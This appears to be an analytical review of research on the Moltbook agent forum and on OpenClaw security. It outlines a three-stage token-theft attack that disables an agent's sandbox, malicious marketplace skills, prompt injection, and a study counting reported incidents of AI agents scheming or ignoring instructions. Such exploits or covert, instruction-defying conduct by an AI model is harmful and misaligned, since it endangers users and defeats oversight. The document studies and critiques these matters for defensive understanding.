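1. The owner installs Moltbook's skill.
2. The agent registers with a single request to Moltbook's server, and the owner confirms the account by email and with a post on X.
3. Following the skill's instructions, the agent adds a line to HEARTBEAT.md. From then on, it regularly downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server and works through it.
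4. On each visit, the agent reads the feed and may write a comment or a post.

The third step lets Moltbook's operators change the behaviour of thousands of agents by editing one file. At first the agents visited about every four hours, and from 5 February they visited every 30 minutes. The skill also suggests topics, including life as an agent and something the agent helped its human with that day (Ning Li, *The Moltbook Illusion*, 2026).

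Researchers could use Moltbook's public interface to collect the text, author, time and score of posts and comments, along with the agents' profiles and sometimes their owners' X accounts. They could not see an agent's backbone model, instruction files, memory or trajectories, so they couldn't tell whether a post followed a heartbeat or a message from the owner. Most of the disputes about Moltbook stem from this missing information.

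The public data are also incomplete. For *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, Holtz (2026) could retrieve at most 1,000 comments per post and could not get a list of who followed whom. Ning Li's collection includes only 11.6% of the 3.86 million comments from the first two weeks.

### Registered accounts and active agents

Moltbook claimed 1.5 million agents soon after it opened. The security company Wiz then found the site's database unprotected. According to Ning Li, Wiz also found that only about 17,000 human accounts were behind those agents, an average of 88 agents per account. Nothing stopped a person from registering agents in an automated loop.

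*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Ming Li, Xirui Li and Zhou, 2026) put the number of registered agents at about 2.6 million, but found that only 38,830 of them, about 1.5%, had published a post by 8 February. *Agents in the Wild* (2026), another early study, counted over 27,000 agents by 5 February.

*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study by number of agents. It merges ten public datasets covering 148,335 agents over one month. The paper gives an average of 137.8 comments per agent, but dividing its total comments by its total agents gives about 21. The higher figure could be an average over only the agents that commented, if there were about 23,000 of them.

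Few agents stayed for long. Of the 53,809 agents that posted or commented at least five times in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, 92.7% had been silent for more than two days when data collection ended on 9 March.

It is also unclear how many people were behind the active agents. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 106,916 X accounts linked to agents, nearly all with exactly one agent each, and concluded that there were no bot farms. But one person can open many X accounts, and 98.8% of the linked accounts still had the default picture. Ning Li found that four Moltbook accounts wrote 32.4% of the comments in the first part of the data, almost all of them on 5 February. When two of these accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, so a single operator seems much more likely than four independent agents.

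### Reciprocity and depth

To measure interaction, researchers draw a network with a link from agent *i* to agent *j* if *i* has replied to something *j* wrote. Reciprocity is the share of links that also have a link in the opposite direction:

r = Σ aᵢⱼaⱼᵢ / Σ aᵢⱼ

Here aᵢⱼ is 1 if the link exists and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose Ada comments on posts by Ben, Cleo and Dan, and only Ben comments on hers. The network has four links, and the two between Ada and Ben are mutual, so reciprocity is 50%.

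| Study | Data up to (2026) | Reciprocity | Posts without a comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 31 January | 19.7% | 5.4% |
| Ming Li and colleagues | 8 February | no figure | 19% |
| Ning Li | 10 February | 1.1% | no figure |
| Feng and colleagues | 28 February | 2.9% | 65.6% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 9 March | 3.3% | 59.6% |

The studies differ on reciprocity partly because they cover different periods. Holtz studied a few thousand agents over three and a half days. Later, a few accounts commented on thousands of posts each, and almost all of these comments created one-way links.

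Missing data also lower the measured reciprocity. A researcher can count a pair as mutual only if the data include both links, so a study that captures a random half of all links will measure about half the true reciprocity. In Ning Li's data, 39% of comments had no author's name, so 1.1% is probably too low. The 3.3% from Zerhoudi and colleagues is based on far more comments.

The paper compares this 3.3% rate with 22% on Twitter and 30–60% on other human platforms. The Twitter figure isn't a fair comparison with replies, because it counts people who follow each other, and a follow takes one click and lasts until somebody cancels it. Even allowing for that difference, 3.3% is very low.

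The share of posts without a comment rose mainly because the number of posts grew so quickly. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 90.1% of posts received a comment in the week before agents started visiting every 30 minutes, and 32.0% in the week after. Agents then published huge numbers of automated posts that "minted" a Moltbook token called mbc-20. Feng and colleagues report 356,389 of these posts on 9 February, 96% of all posts that day. They made up 57.2% of posts over the whole month, so spam largely explains the finding that nearly two thirds of posts got no comment.

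Conversation depth is better evidence, because it was low even before the flood. A comment on a post has depth 1, a reply to that comment has depth 2, and so on. In Holtz's early data, the average depth was 1.07, and 93.5% of comments received no reply. In data covering 40 days, Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 85.6% of threads with comments never went beyond depth 1, and that 91.4% of authors never commented in their own threads.

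Fast comments are weak evidence that agents don't read the posts. The median time to a first comment was 24 seconds in Holtz's data and 55 seconds in the longer study, and Zerhoudi and colleagues infer that agents were not really reading. But if 10,000 agents each visit every 30 minutes at random times, more than five arrive every second, and one of them could easily read a post and answer it within a minute.

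### The shape of the network

Holtz also calculated several standard measures of the network as a whole:

| Measure | Meaning | Moltbook |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of activity | 0 if all agents are equally active, 1 if one agent does everything | 0.839 |
| Average path length | Links on the shortest route between two agents | 2.91 |
| Local clustering | Share of an agent's contacts that are linked to each other, averaged over agents | 0.470 |
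| Global clustering | Share of all chains A–B–C in which A and C are also linked | 0.043 |
| Assortativity | Correlation between the numbers of contacts at the two ends of a link | −0.210 |

Short paths and high local clustering make this a "small-world" network, like many human networks. Holtz points out that non-social networks can have the same structure. The negative assortativity means that very active agents mostly interacted with inactive ones, as one would expect if a few accounts commented on everybody's posts.

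*Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (Hou and Ji, 2026) compares the forum with published figures for human networks. Moltbook had 161,320 links among 17,417 agents, about as many as in a human network of that size. The top 10% of agents received nearly half of all incoming interactions.

They then shuffled the network many times, keeping each agent's number of incoming and outgoing links but changing its partners. The real network had more clustering than the shuffled ones and higher modularity, meaning that more of its links fell inside separate groups of agents. Differences in activity alone therefore can't explain the structure. But agents that read the same feed at the same time will comment on the same posts, which could produce groups even if no agent prefers another.

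Hou and Ji also report more clustering than in nearly all the human networks. This is hard to reconcile with Holtz's results, because their formula is for global clustering, which Holtz found to be low.

### Whether agents respond to upvotes

Researchers disagree most clearly about rewards. Feng and colleagues conclude that agents respond strongly to upvotes, while Ming Li and colleagues conclude that agents ignore them.

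Feng and colleagues found each agent's most upvoted post and calculated what share of all its posts came afterwards. They read a share above 50% as a sign that the upvotes had made the agent more active. The average was about 60% for the agents with the most karma (the forum's running score of approval) and about 35% for those in the middle of the ranking.

They did not compare this with what would happen by chance. If an agent has *n* posts and any of them is equally likely to be its best, the expected share of its posts that come after the best one is (*n* − 1)/(2*n*). This is 33% for an agent with three posts and nearly 50% for one with a hundred. Agents with little karma probably had few posts, so chance could explain most of the difference between the groups.

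The 60% figure could also arise without agents responding to rewards. When agents began visiting every 30 minutes, they had eight times as many opportunities to post. Any agent whose best post came before 5 February would probably post more afterwards, whether or not it had noticed the upvotes.

Feng and colleagues found that 71% of 9,214 agents wrote posts less similar to their profile description after their most successful post. Upvotes may not be the cause, because similarity to the profile declined over the first week in general, and an agent that started minting tokens would show the same change. Repeating the calculation with a randomly chosen post from each agent, instead of its most successful one, would show how much of the drift is related to upvotes.

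Ming Li and colleagues did include a chance comparison. Their test works like this:

1. Take ten consecutive posts by an agent and convert each into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
2. Find the average position of the three posts with the highest scores and of the three with the lowest.
3. Check whether the agent's next ten posts move towards the high-scoring group and away from the low-scoring one.
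4. Shuffle the scores among the ten posts and repeat the calculation.

The real scores predicted the agents' later posts no better than shuffled scores did. In a similar test, after agents commented on a post, their own posts did not become more like it. These tests are much better designed, but they could miss a weak effect. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 53.9% of posts received no upvotes, and an agent can learn little from its scores if most of its ten posts have the same score.

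Both conclusions could also be partly right, because an agent could post more often after a success without changing what it writes about. But the published evidence that agents respond to upvotes at all is weak.

### Community norms

Feng and colleagues also report that agents converge on the norms of their communities. They grouped similar posts within each of 189 communities that had at least 100 posts, which gave 861 groups in total. A language model classified 406 of the groups (47%) as following a clear convention, based on ten typical posts from each.

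Ming Li and colleagues compared each post with the ten most similar posts from the same day. The similarity between them rose for about three days and then levelled off. This is good evidence of repetition but not of convergence, because they did not test whether newcomers' posts became more like those already in the community. Some of the repetition is copying. Holtz found that 34.1% of messages were exact duplicates and seven texts made up 16.1% of everything written.

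Communities also had little focus. Zerhoudi and colleagues sorted posts into 13 topics and found that 92.5% of the 863 communities they examined covered nearly all of them in similar proportions. The travel community had no posts about travel. This is compatible with Feng and colleagues' result, since a community can repeat a few formats while discussing many topics.

The reaction to the token posts looks more like a norm. Feng and colleagues found 886 posts that discussed the flood, 305 of which complained about it. Complaints appeared in 30 communities that had received no token posts. The complaints were few among more than a million posts, and nobody has shown that they changed any agent's behaviour.

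Ming Li and colleagues looked for shared knowledge by publishing 45 posts that asked agents to recommend influential accounts or notable posts. Only 15 received comments, and only one received a valid recommendation. They conclude that the agents had no shared memory of which accounts were influential. The 30 posts without comments are weak evidence for this, because about two thirds of all posts after 5 February received none. The 14 posts that received comments but no valid recommendation are stronger evidence.

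### Edits to the platform's instructions

Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files to see what happened when its operators changed them.

| Change | Week before | Week after |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on an agent's first day (8 February) | 32.9 actions per new agent | 4.0 |
| Ban on promoting cryptocurrency in the main community (14 February) | 24,055 such posts a day | 4,167 |

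They conclude that agents follow firm rules and explicit steps in the checklist but ignore general advice, such as a request to upvote good posts. Voting was not a step in the checklist, and 97.3% of comments received no upvotes.

This explanation fits what a heartbeat does, but the individual effects are less certain. Cryptocurrency's share of the main community fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%. Given these figures, total posts there must have fallen by about 80%, so most of the decline in cryptocurrency posts had little to do with the ban. The average for new agents could have dropped because the limit stopped a few extremely active ones, and the median would show whether the typical newcomer's behaviour changed.

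### How much people wrote

*Agents in the Wild* describes Moltbook as a place where people can't post directly and have to go through an AI assistant. In practice people had several ways to influence what appeared:

- An owner could tell an agent what to post, or write a persona that made certain posts likely.
- Anyone with an agent's access key could post in its name without running a language model at all. The exposed database contained about 1.5 million keys.
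- People could also invent posts. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, traced several viral screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that had never been on Moltbook.

Ning Li tried to measure this influence from the timing of posts. An agent that posts only when its heartbeat wakes it should post at regular intervals, while a person sends instructions at irregular times. Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation (CoV), which is the standard deviation of the intervals between an agent's posts divided by their average. Intervals of 4.0, 4.2, 3.8 and 4.0 hours have a CoV of about 0.04, while intervals of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours have the same average but a CoV of about 1.7.

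Ning Li treated agents with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. The method requires at least five posts, which only 9,838 of the 55,932 agents had.

| CoV | Interpretation | Share of the 9,838 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Unclear | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | Human-influenced | 54.8% |

### What could mislead the timing test

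An agent doesn't have to post at every heartbeat. If it posts with probability *p* at each heartbeat, independently of its earlier behaviour, the CoV of the intervals between its posts is √(1 − *p*). An agent that posts at half of its heartbeats has a CoV of about 0.71 and counts as unclear, even though nobody is prompting it. It would have to post at three quarters or more of its heartbeats to count as autonomous.

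This alone can't push the CoV above 1.0, but platform changes and outages can. An agent that posts every four hours for two days and then, after the change on 5 February, every 30 minutes for two days has a CoV of about 1.2, even though it follows its schedule perfectly. An agent that posts every four hours for two days, goes silent for 44 hours while the site is down, and then posts every four hours for another four days has a CoV of about 1.3. Ning Li's description of the method mentions removing intervals under a second but not the gap left by the outage.

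Ordinary scripts can also act at irregular intervals. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 most active agents that were still running at the end of their study and found 99 of them irregular. The agents' median intervals were under four minutes, and one agent had performed 58,995 actions with a median interval of 0.012 seconds. No person was prompting those actions one at a time. Irregular timing therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a person is prompting the agent, although these figures include comments, while Ning Li used only posts.

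The test can also mistake human-directed posts for autonomous ones. A person can write posts and have a script publish them every four hours. An owner can also put an instruction to promote a cryptocurrency into the agent's files, and the agent will carry it out on its heartbeat schedule.

Ning Li used the outage as the main check on the method. After the security breach, the site went down and reset all access keys, so owners had to reconnect their agents. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, which Ning Li takes as confirmation that people were operating them. But any agent that posted both before and after the outage has a long gap in its record, which makes its timing look irregular whether or not a person was operating it.

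Ning Li's paper also gives inconsistent dates for the outage. It describes a 44-hour outage from 31 January to 3 February, but the times it gives are about 68 hours apart. Ming Li and colleagues recorded 19,753 agents in the network on 2 February and list no activity for 1 February, which would fit a 44-hour outage that ended on 2 February. In that case, the six hours that Ning Li analysed would have come about a day after the real restart. The paper is also inconsistent about whether human-operated or heartbeat-driven agents came back first. Ning Li acknowledges doing the whole study in under three weeks and warns that errors may remain.

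### Where the famous posts came from

Ning Li also traced six topics that had made headlines to the first account to mention each one. The claims of consciousness, Crustafarianism and the cryptocurrency promotion began with irregular accounts, and the manifestos against humanity began with an unclear one. The timing test could not classify the first accounts for the other two topics, a supposed secret language and the phrase "my human". No topic began with a clearly autonomous agent, and Ning Li concludes that people were behind most of these stories.

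But the test classified few accounts as autonomous. Four accounts picked at random from those it could classify would have about a 51% chance of including no autonomous ones (0.847⁴), so the result is close to what chance would produce.

Ning Li's other evidence is that the topics became less common after the restart. The manifestos fell from 0.43% of posts to 0.06%. People may have stopped prompting them, but the news may also have moved on, or token spam may have crowded out other posts. The phrase "my human", which Ning Li attributes to the platform's own suggestions, also became much less common.

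People quite likely wrote or prompted some of the most famous posts, since doing so was easy and could bring money and attention. The timing data can't establish how many, but the agents' trajectories could, because they show what triggered each run. Researchers would probably learn more from records shared by a few hundred volunteers than from another million posts.

### Shared models and shared prompts

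Even without human interference, agreement between agents needn't mean that they influenced one another. Many may run on the same backbone model. Only 1.5% of the agents studied by Zerhoudi and colleagues listed a model in their profile, but 89% of that group listed Claude. Two copies of one model that read similar instructions may write similar things without seeing each other's posts.

Holtz found the phrase "my human" in about 9.4% of messages on Moltbook and thought it had become a cultural norm there, but Ning Li found it in the skill file that every new agent reads. The instruction files may also explain why the main community held 63.4% of all posts, since it was the only community named in their code examples.

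Training could also explain the talk of consciousness, since language models' training data includes a great deal of fiction and philosophy about thinking machines. Holtz reports that 68.1% of unique messages contained a word related to identity or the self, but the word list includes "think", "feel" and "mind", which are common in all sorts of conversations.

Ming Li and colleagues suggest that what an agent writes about depends mainly on its model and its initial prompt. Their tests are consistent with this, but the team couldn't see the agents' models or prompts. To test the idea directly, researchers could run the same agents with the same files on two copies of the forum, one where they see each other's posts and one where they see only old posts from elsewhere. If the same religion or slang appears in both, the agents didn't need to interact to produce it.

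### Groups that researchers set up themselves

Researchers had built small societies of agents before Moltbook. The best known example is Generative Agents (2023), in which Joon Sung Park and colleagues at Stanford put 25 characters into a simulated town. Each had a written biography and a memory of everything it had seen and done. The researchers gave one character the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party. Two simulated days later, 13 of the 25 knew about the party, and five of the 12 invited characters came.

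The five-person party was tiny compared with Moltbook, but it provides much better evidence of social influence. The researchers planted the idea themselves, so they knew where it came from. They could also search the characters' memories for the conversation in which each one heard about the party, which nobody can do for Crustafarianism on Moltbook.

Later simulations were larger. Ming Li and colleagues list Project Sid, with about 1,000 agents, and Chirper.ai, a social network with about 65,000.

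The drawback of such simulations is that researchers tend to design them to produce social behaviour. Zerhoudi and colleagues point out that simulated agents receive goals, memory and a social setting. By contrast, the paper describes Moltbook's agents as having no lasting memory between sessions. That isn't quite right for OpenClaw, which keeps memory files, but an agent may never write anything about Moltbook in them. An agent that doesn't record whom it talked to can hardly form a relationship, which might explain the low reciprocity better than any lack of sociability in the model.

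Researchers could test that explanation by running a private forum with a few hundred OpenClaw agents, half of them instructed to take notes on the agents they meet. They would have every trajectory and know that no outsider had written the posts. They could also settle the argument about rewards by upvoting randomly chosen posts. A 2013 experiment did this with people and found that a single random upvote made further upvotes 32% more likely. The researchers could check whether agents that received random upvotes then posted more, or wrote more posts like the upvoted ones.

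## Whether open agents spread faster than safeguards

Anyone can copy an open agent framework, so it can reach a great many people before anybody has checked it properly. In February 2026, SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* concluded that adoption of OpenClaw was outpacing hardening, the work of making software more difficult to attack. As a general argument against open agents, this concern has four steps:

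1. People adopt an open framework within days or weeks.
2. Researchers, developers and governments need longer than that to find faults, fix them and make rules.
3. Nobody can recall the copies that people have already installed.
4. Harm therefore arrives before protection.

If open agents do spread faster than safeguards, that weakens the agent overhang argument, which assumes people will have time to learn from weak agents. OpenClaw is a good test case because its releases, faults and fixes are public, and several companies have tried to count its copies from outside.

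### A timeline of OpenClaw

Many of the dates below come from *The OpenClaw security crisis* by Kasabji, the head of threat intelligence at the Conscia Group. Day 0 is 26 January 2026, when an announcement on the forum Hacker News drew wide attention to the project.

| Day | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −63 | 24 November 2025 | First release |
| −11 | 15 January 2026 | A US government centre is already asking for advice on agent security |
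| −1 to 5 | 25–31 January | Copies that anyone can reach over the internet rise from about 1,000 to over 21,000 |
| 0 | 26 January | Automated scanning for vulnerable copies begins within hours |
| 4 | 30 January | The project fixes a fault that let attackers take over an agent; an OECD monitor lists an incident |
| 21 | 16 February | A first wave of security checks ends with 73 advisories |
| 22 | 17 February | NIST, the US standards institute, launches its AI Agent Standards Initiative |
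| 28 | 23 February | *Agents of Chaos* appears |
| 44 | 11 March | Chinese authorities restrict OpenClaw in state offices |
| 109 | 15 May | The project has published 602 advisories |

OpenClaw spread fast in late January, when the number of reachable copies doubled about every 32 hours. It had been public for two months by then, so there had been time to examine it, but few people had a reason to look closely at a hobby project with so few users.

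The 24 days between the OECD entry and *Agents of Chaos* overstate how long the researchers took to start. Shapira and colleagues were already partway through their study on 10 February, so they had started within 11 days of the entry. They spent the rest of the time running the experiment and writing it up.

The first harm also came before the date of the entry. OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Exposes Widespread Security Vulnerabilities and Data Leaks* is a machine-written summary of press coverage, which the OECD does not present as its official view. It mentions leaked passwords and keys, and scams through hijacked accounts, all of which must have happened before journalists wrote about them.

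### How many copies were exposed

Three counts of exposed OpenClaw installations often appear in articles and papers: about 1,800, 18,000 and 220,000. They measure different things, so together they do not show that exposure grew more than a hundredfold.

An exposed instance is a running copy that anyone on the internet can reach. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild*, based on the company's regular internet scans, found 21,639 exposed instances on 31 January, though most required an access token, so reaching them was not enough to control them.

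The figure of 1,800 comes from the OECD entry, which describes instances that leaked sensitive data. These may be a subset of the instances Censys found. Or the figure may be a count of all exposed instances from a few days earlier, since at that week's growth rate the total would have passed 1,800 around 26 January.

After *Agents of Chaos* came out, Futurism reported a figure of 18,000 instances, which it credited to the security company Gen Threat Labs. That is fewer than Censys had found weeks before, so Gen probably used an older scan or a narrower definition. Futurism also reported that almost 15% of these instances contain malicious instructions. An outside scan can't normally read an agent's instructions, so the figure may instead be the share of published skills that contain malicious instructions.

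Wang, Tu and colleagues give 220,000 as the number of deployed OpenClaw instances, citing the magazine HackMag. Penligent, a security company's blog, traces HackMag's figure to a live SecurityScorecard dashboard of exposed instances. Nobody knows how many people have installed OpenClaw, because scans don't detect copies that accept connections only from their own computer.

SecurityScorecard's count of exposed OpenClaw instances rose from about 40,000 to more than 135,000 in three days. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* gives 40,214 instances at 28,663 internet addresses, so counting addresses would have lowered the figure by 29%. SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026) dates SecurityScorecard's report to 9 February, and Constantinescu's *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online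 as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (2026) gave the higher figure three days later. SecurityScorecard found its first 40,000 within 24 hours of starting to scan, so some of the later rise may reflect a more complete search rather than new users.

Two counts from March differ even more. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) found 63,070 instances on 31 March. According to Claw Times, a Cato Networks executive found almost 500,000 during an interview at the RSAC 2026 security conference, up from 230,000 the week before. Both used Censys data, so the gap probably comes from the search terms. CyberDesserts searched only four ports (numbered connection points) that OpenClaw uses, so it would have missed any copy its owner had put behind an ordinary web address.

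| Count | Date (2026) | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,800 | 30 January | Instances that leaked data, or possibly all exposed instances a few days earlier |
| 21,639 | 31 January | Control pages with one of the project's two earlier names in the title |
| 40,214 | 9 February | Instances from the start of SecurityScorecard's scan |
| 135,000 | 12 February | A later figure from SecurityScorecard |
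| 18,000 | Reported after 23 February | Exposed instances, from a scan of unclear date |
| 220,000 | After 12 February | A still later reading of SecurityScorecard's dashboard |
| 63,070 | 31 March | Instances on four OpenClaw ports |
| 500,000 | RSAC 2026 | A live search of Censys |

CyberDesserts compared 63,070 with 135,000 and concluded that exposure had fallen by 53% since February. That decline is doubtful, because the two figures come from different scanners and the dashboard later went well above 135,000. Using the Cato figure instead, exposure would have nearly quadrupled. The most reliable growth figure is still from the last week of January, when Censys tracked the increase itself.

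Mixing counts from different dates also distorts estimates of risk. *ASTELD* (2026) repeats the figure of 500,000 exposed instances and says attackers could directly exploit over 15,000 of them, which would be about 3%. In February, SecurityScorecard flagged 35.4% of instances as vulnerable, and 35.4% of its first 40,214 instances is about 14,200. The 15,000 figure therefore appears to date from February, while the 500,000 total is much later.

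### How quickly people found and fixed faults

The fault that the project fixed on 30 January shows why a count of exposed copies can also be too low. Mav Levin, a researcher at the security company depthfirst, discovered it. Kasabji describes an attack in three stages:

1. The victim clicks a link to OpenClaw's control page that contains the address of the attacker's server. The page connects to that server automatically and sends it the victim's access token.
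2. A web page written by the attacker, open in the victim's browser, connects to the gateway on the victim's own computer. The gateway accepts the connection because it doesn't check which website it came from.
3. With the token, the attacker can change the agent's settings, including its sandbox, and run commands.

The attack works even on a copy of OpenClaw that accepts only local connections, because the victim's browser runs on the same computer. Owners who followed the usual advice to keep OpenClaw off the internet were still at risk until they installed the new version.

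The fix came quickly, four days after the Hacker News announcement, but in that time thousands of people installed a vulnerable version while others were already scanning for targets.

Many more faults followed. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counts 470 advisories (notices describing a security fault) in three waves:

| Period (2026) | Advisories | Per day |
|---|---|---|
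| 31 January–16 February | 73 | 4.3 |
| 17–28 February | 150 | 12.5 |
| 1 March–15 April | 247 | 5.4 |

The second wave arrived while developers were still merging fixes for the first, so for a time outsiders were finding faults faster than developers could fix them. Many concerned the gateway, which connects all the other parts, so an attacker who controls it can reach the whole system.

OpenClaw received a great deal of security checking in its first months of popularity, though counts of the flaws found vary by source. *ASTELD* reports more than 100 advisories on public trackers in the five months after OpenClaw's breakout, and Kasabji reports that Kaspersky found 512 vulnerabilities in a single audit.

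*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) provides the best evidence for the reply that open code lets outsiders find and repair faults. It collected the 602 advisories that the project had published by 15 May and traced 472 of them (78%) to the exact code change that fixed the fault. The other 130 may have fixes too, but their records didn't identify them. The paper also recovered the faulty files for 446 advisories and built a benchmark from them, which outsiders can't do with a closed agent because they can't see old versions of its code.

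The number of security advisories for a product depends on how many faults it has and how many people look for them, and a company that finds a fault in its own product may fix it without telling anyone. OpenClaw's hundreds of advisories therefore don't show that it is less safe than a closed product with a handful. But publishing a fix also shows attackers how to break into copies that nobody has updated.

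Some weaknesses, such as prompt injection, have no patch. Kasabji cites the programmer Simon Willison, who calls the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send messages out the "lethal trifecta". An agent that handles email has all three. Developers can limit the damage, but controlled tests have found high attack rates even with the latest models of early 2026. The claim that protection lags behind adoption is therefore weak for ordinary software faults but much stronger for prompt injection.

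### Unsafe skills

Skills posed a different problem because early in 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish one on ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace, and nobody reviewed the code.

Oren Yomtov of Koi Security audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, or 12%. He traced 335 of them to a single campaign, which researchers named ClawHavoc. The skills posed as cryptocurrency wallets, YouTube tools and similar products. In the documentation, the attackers told users to install something else first, usually by pasting a command into a terminal. The command installed a program that stole passwords. The attackers deceived the user rather than the agent, so a more careful model might not have helped.

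By 16 February, researchers had confirmed that 824 of the more than 10,700 skills in the marketplace were malicious, or about 8%. Kasabji also quotes a share of roughly 20%, based on a count of about 900 by the antivirus company Bitdefender. That share implies a total of about 4,500 skills, so Bitdefender may have counted when the marketplace was smaller. OpenClaw has since arranged for the scanning service VirusTotal to check uploads.

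The largest study of unsafe skills, *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), draws on 42,447 skills collected in December 2025, before the boom, from two general marketplaces, skills.rest and skillsmp.com. Removing duplicates and skills that were deleted, very short or not in English left 31,132. Its detection program, SkillScan, combined fixed rules for suspicious code with language models that classified the text. It flagged 26.1% of the skills for at least one of 14 patterns.

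| Type of pattern | Share of skills |
|---|---|
| Could send private data out | 13.3% |
| Could gain more access than the skill needs | 11.8% |
| Any high-severity pattern | 5.2% |

Liu and colleagues use the word "vulnerability" broadly, to include malicious code, careless code and patterns that are merely risky, such as installing another package without specifying its version. Skills for security testing had the highest rate, 67.4%, partly because legitimate testing tools do many of the same things as attacks. The 5.2% figure is closer to the share of skills that are malicious, but it too is based on patterns in the code, not evidence of the skill author's intent.

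They also checked SkillScan against 200 skills that people had labelled by hand. Its precision was 86.7%, so about 13% of the skills it flagged were fine. Its recall was 82.5%, so it missed about 17% of the unsafe ones. If those rates hold for the whole collection, the true share of unsafe skills is

26.1% × 0.867 / 0.825 = 27.4%

At these rates, about 1,100 of the 8,126 skills that SkillScan flagged would be false alarms, and it would have missed about 1,500 others. These errors almost cancel out in the total, but they matter a lot for individual skills. The rates may also not hold across the marketplaces, because precision falls when unsafe skills are rarer. If the test sample contained a higher proportion of unsafe skills than the marketplaces do, the true share is lower than estimated. Excluding 7,353 deleted skills could instead have made the estimate too low, since marketplaces and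 users probably remove malicious skills more often than harmless ones.

Liu and colleagues also found that skills with scripts were "2.12× more likely" to have a vulnerability than skills with only instructions. That figure is an odds ratio, so it overstates how much more likely a vulnerability was. For example, if 24% of the skills without scripts had a vulnerability, an odds ratio of 2.12 would mean that about 40% of those with scripts had one, which is 1.7 times the rate.

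The study didn't cover ClawHub, but people writing about OpenClaw have used its result. For example, Wang, Ba and colleagues cite Cisco for a finding of 26% among about 31,000 skills, which appears to be the same result. Skills are also not specific to open agents. Anthropic published the format as an open standard in October 2025, and Claude Code uses it, as do OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini command-line tools.

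The timing weakens the argument that safeguards lag because research is slow. Liu and colleagues had their data a month before most people had heard of OpenClaw. In the same month, researchers at Cato showed that a skill for making GIFs could download ransomware once a user approved it. People already knew that unreviewed skills were dangerous when ClawHub opened without reviewing them. Faster research would not have changed that, but a rule requiring marketplaces to check uploads might have.

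### Official responses

The US government started work on agent security before OpenClaw's boom. ANSI's *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026) reported on 15 January that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) wanted advice on how to measure and improve the security of agents. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and used to be the US AI Safety Institute.

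Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced AI Agent Standards Initiative* dates the larger initiative to 17 February, 22 days after the Hacker News announcement. According to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the initiative aims to support industry-led standards, help communities develop and maintain open-source agent protocols, and fund or carry out research on agent security and identity.

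NIST's initiative grew out of earlier work, so those 22 days don't measure how fast it reacted to OpenClaw. That period also ended with an announcement, not a standard. Pillsbury, a law firm, listed deadlines for public comments on 9 March, 20 March and 2 April, so NIST was still gathering views more than nine weeks after the boom. Pillsbury expected the resulting standards to affect government purchasing and financial supervision later. Until then, the initiative placed no obligations on the OpenClaw project or its users.

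China acted more directly. CyberDesserts, citing Bloomberg, reports that on 11 March it barred state-run enterprises and government agencies from installing OpenClaw on office devices. Bank employees had to declare any copies they already had. Meanwhile, local governments in Shenzhen and Wuxi were subsidising companies that built on OpenClaw. At the end of the month, about half the instances CyberDesserts found were on Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu cloud services, mostly outside the offices the restrictions covered.

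Official safeguards clearly took longer than adoption. They would probably take longer for a closed agent too, because consulting on a standard takes months whether or not the code is public.

### Incidents that users posted on X

The argument's conclusion, that harm comes before protection, requires evidence of harm as well as of exposure. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, looked for evidence of harm in screenshots and shared chats that people had posted on X.

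Scheming here means covertly pursuing goals that differ from what the developer or user intends. The count also includes "scheming-related" behaviour, which needs only one of the two elements, covertness or a differing goal. An agent that openly ignores an instruction therefore counts.

The classification had four stages:

1. They collected posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting scheming or a strong reaction such as shock, and included an image or a link to a chat. This gave 3,391,950 posts.
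2. A cheap language model removed posts that were clearly irrelevant, with instructions to keep anything doubtful. This left 183,420.
3. Claude Opus 4.6 read each remaining post and its images and gave it a score from 0 to 9. A score of 5 required clear evidence of misaligned or covert behaviour, with an ordinary mistake the less plausible explanation. 895 posts scored 5 or more.
4. They merged posts about the same event and excluded experiments, which left 698 incidents.

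The 183,420 posts are possible reports that passed a deliberately loose filter, although the paper's abstract describes them as transcripts. Fewer than one in 200 scored high enough to count.

Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, the minimum, so a slightly stricter scorer would have found far fewer. Only 30 scored 7 or more, and none scored 9.

To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones, was 0.70 between the experts and 0.77 between Claude and their combined scores. This is good agreement, but the sample is too small to detect rare mistakes, which matter when nearly all the posts are irrelevant. If Claude wrongly gave 5 or more to one in a thousand of the 183,420 posts, that would produce about 180 false reports, a fifth of the 895.

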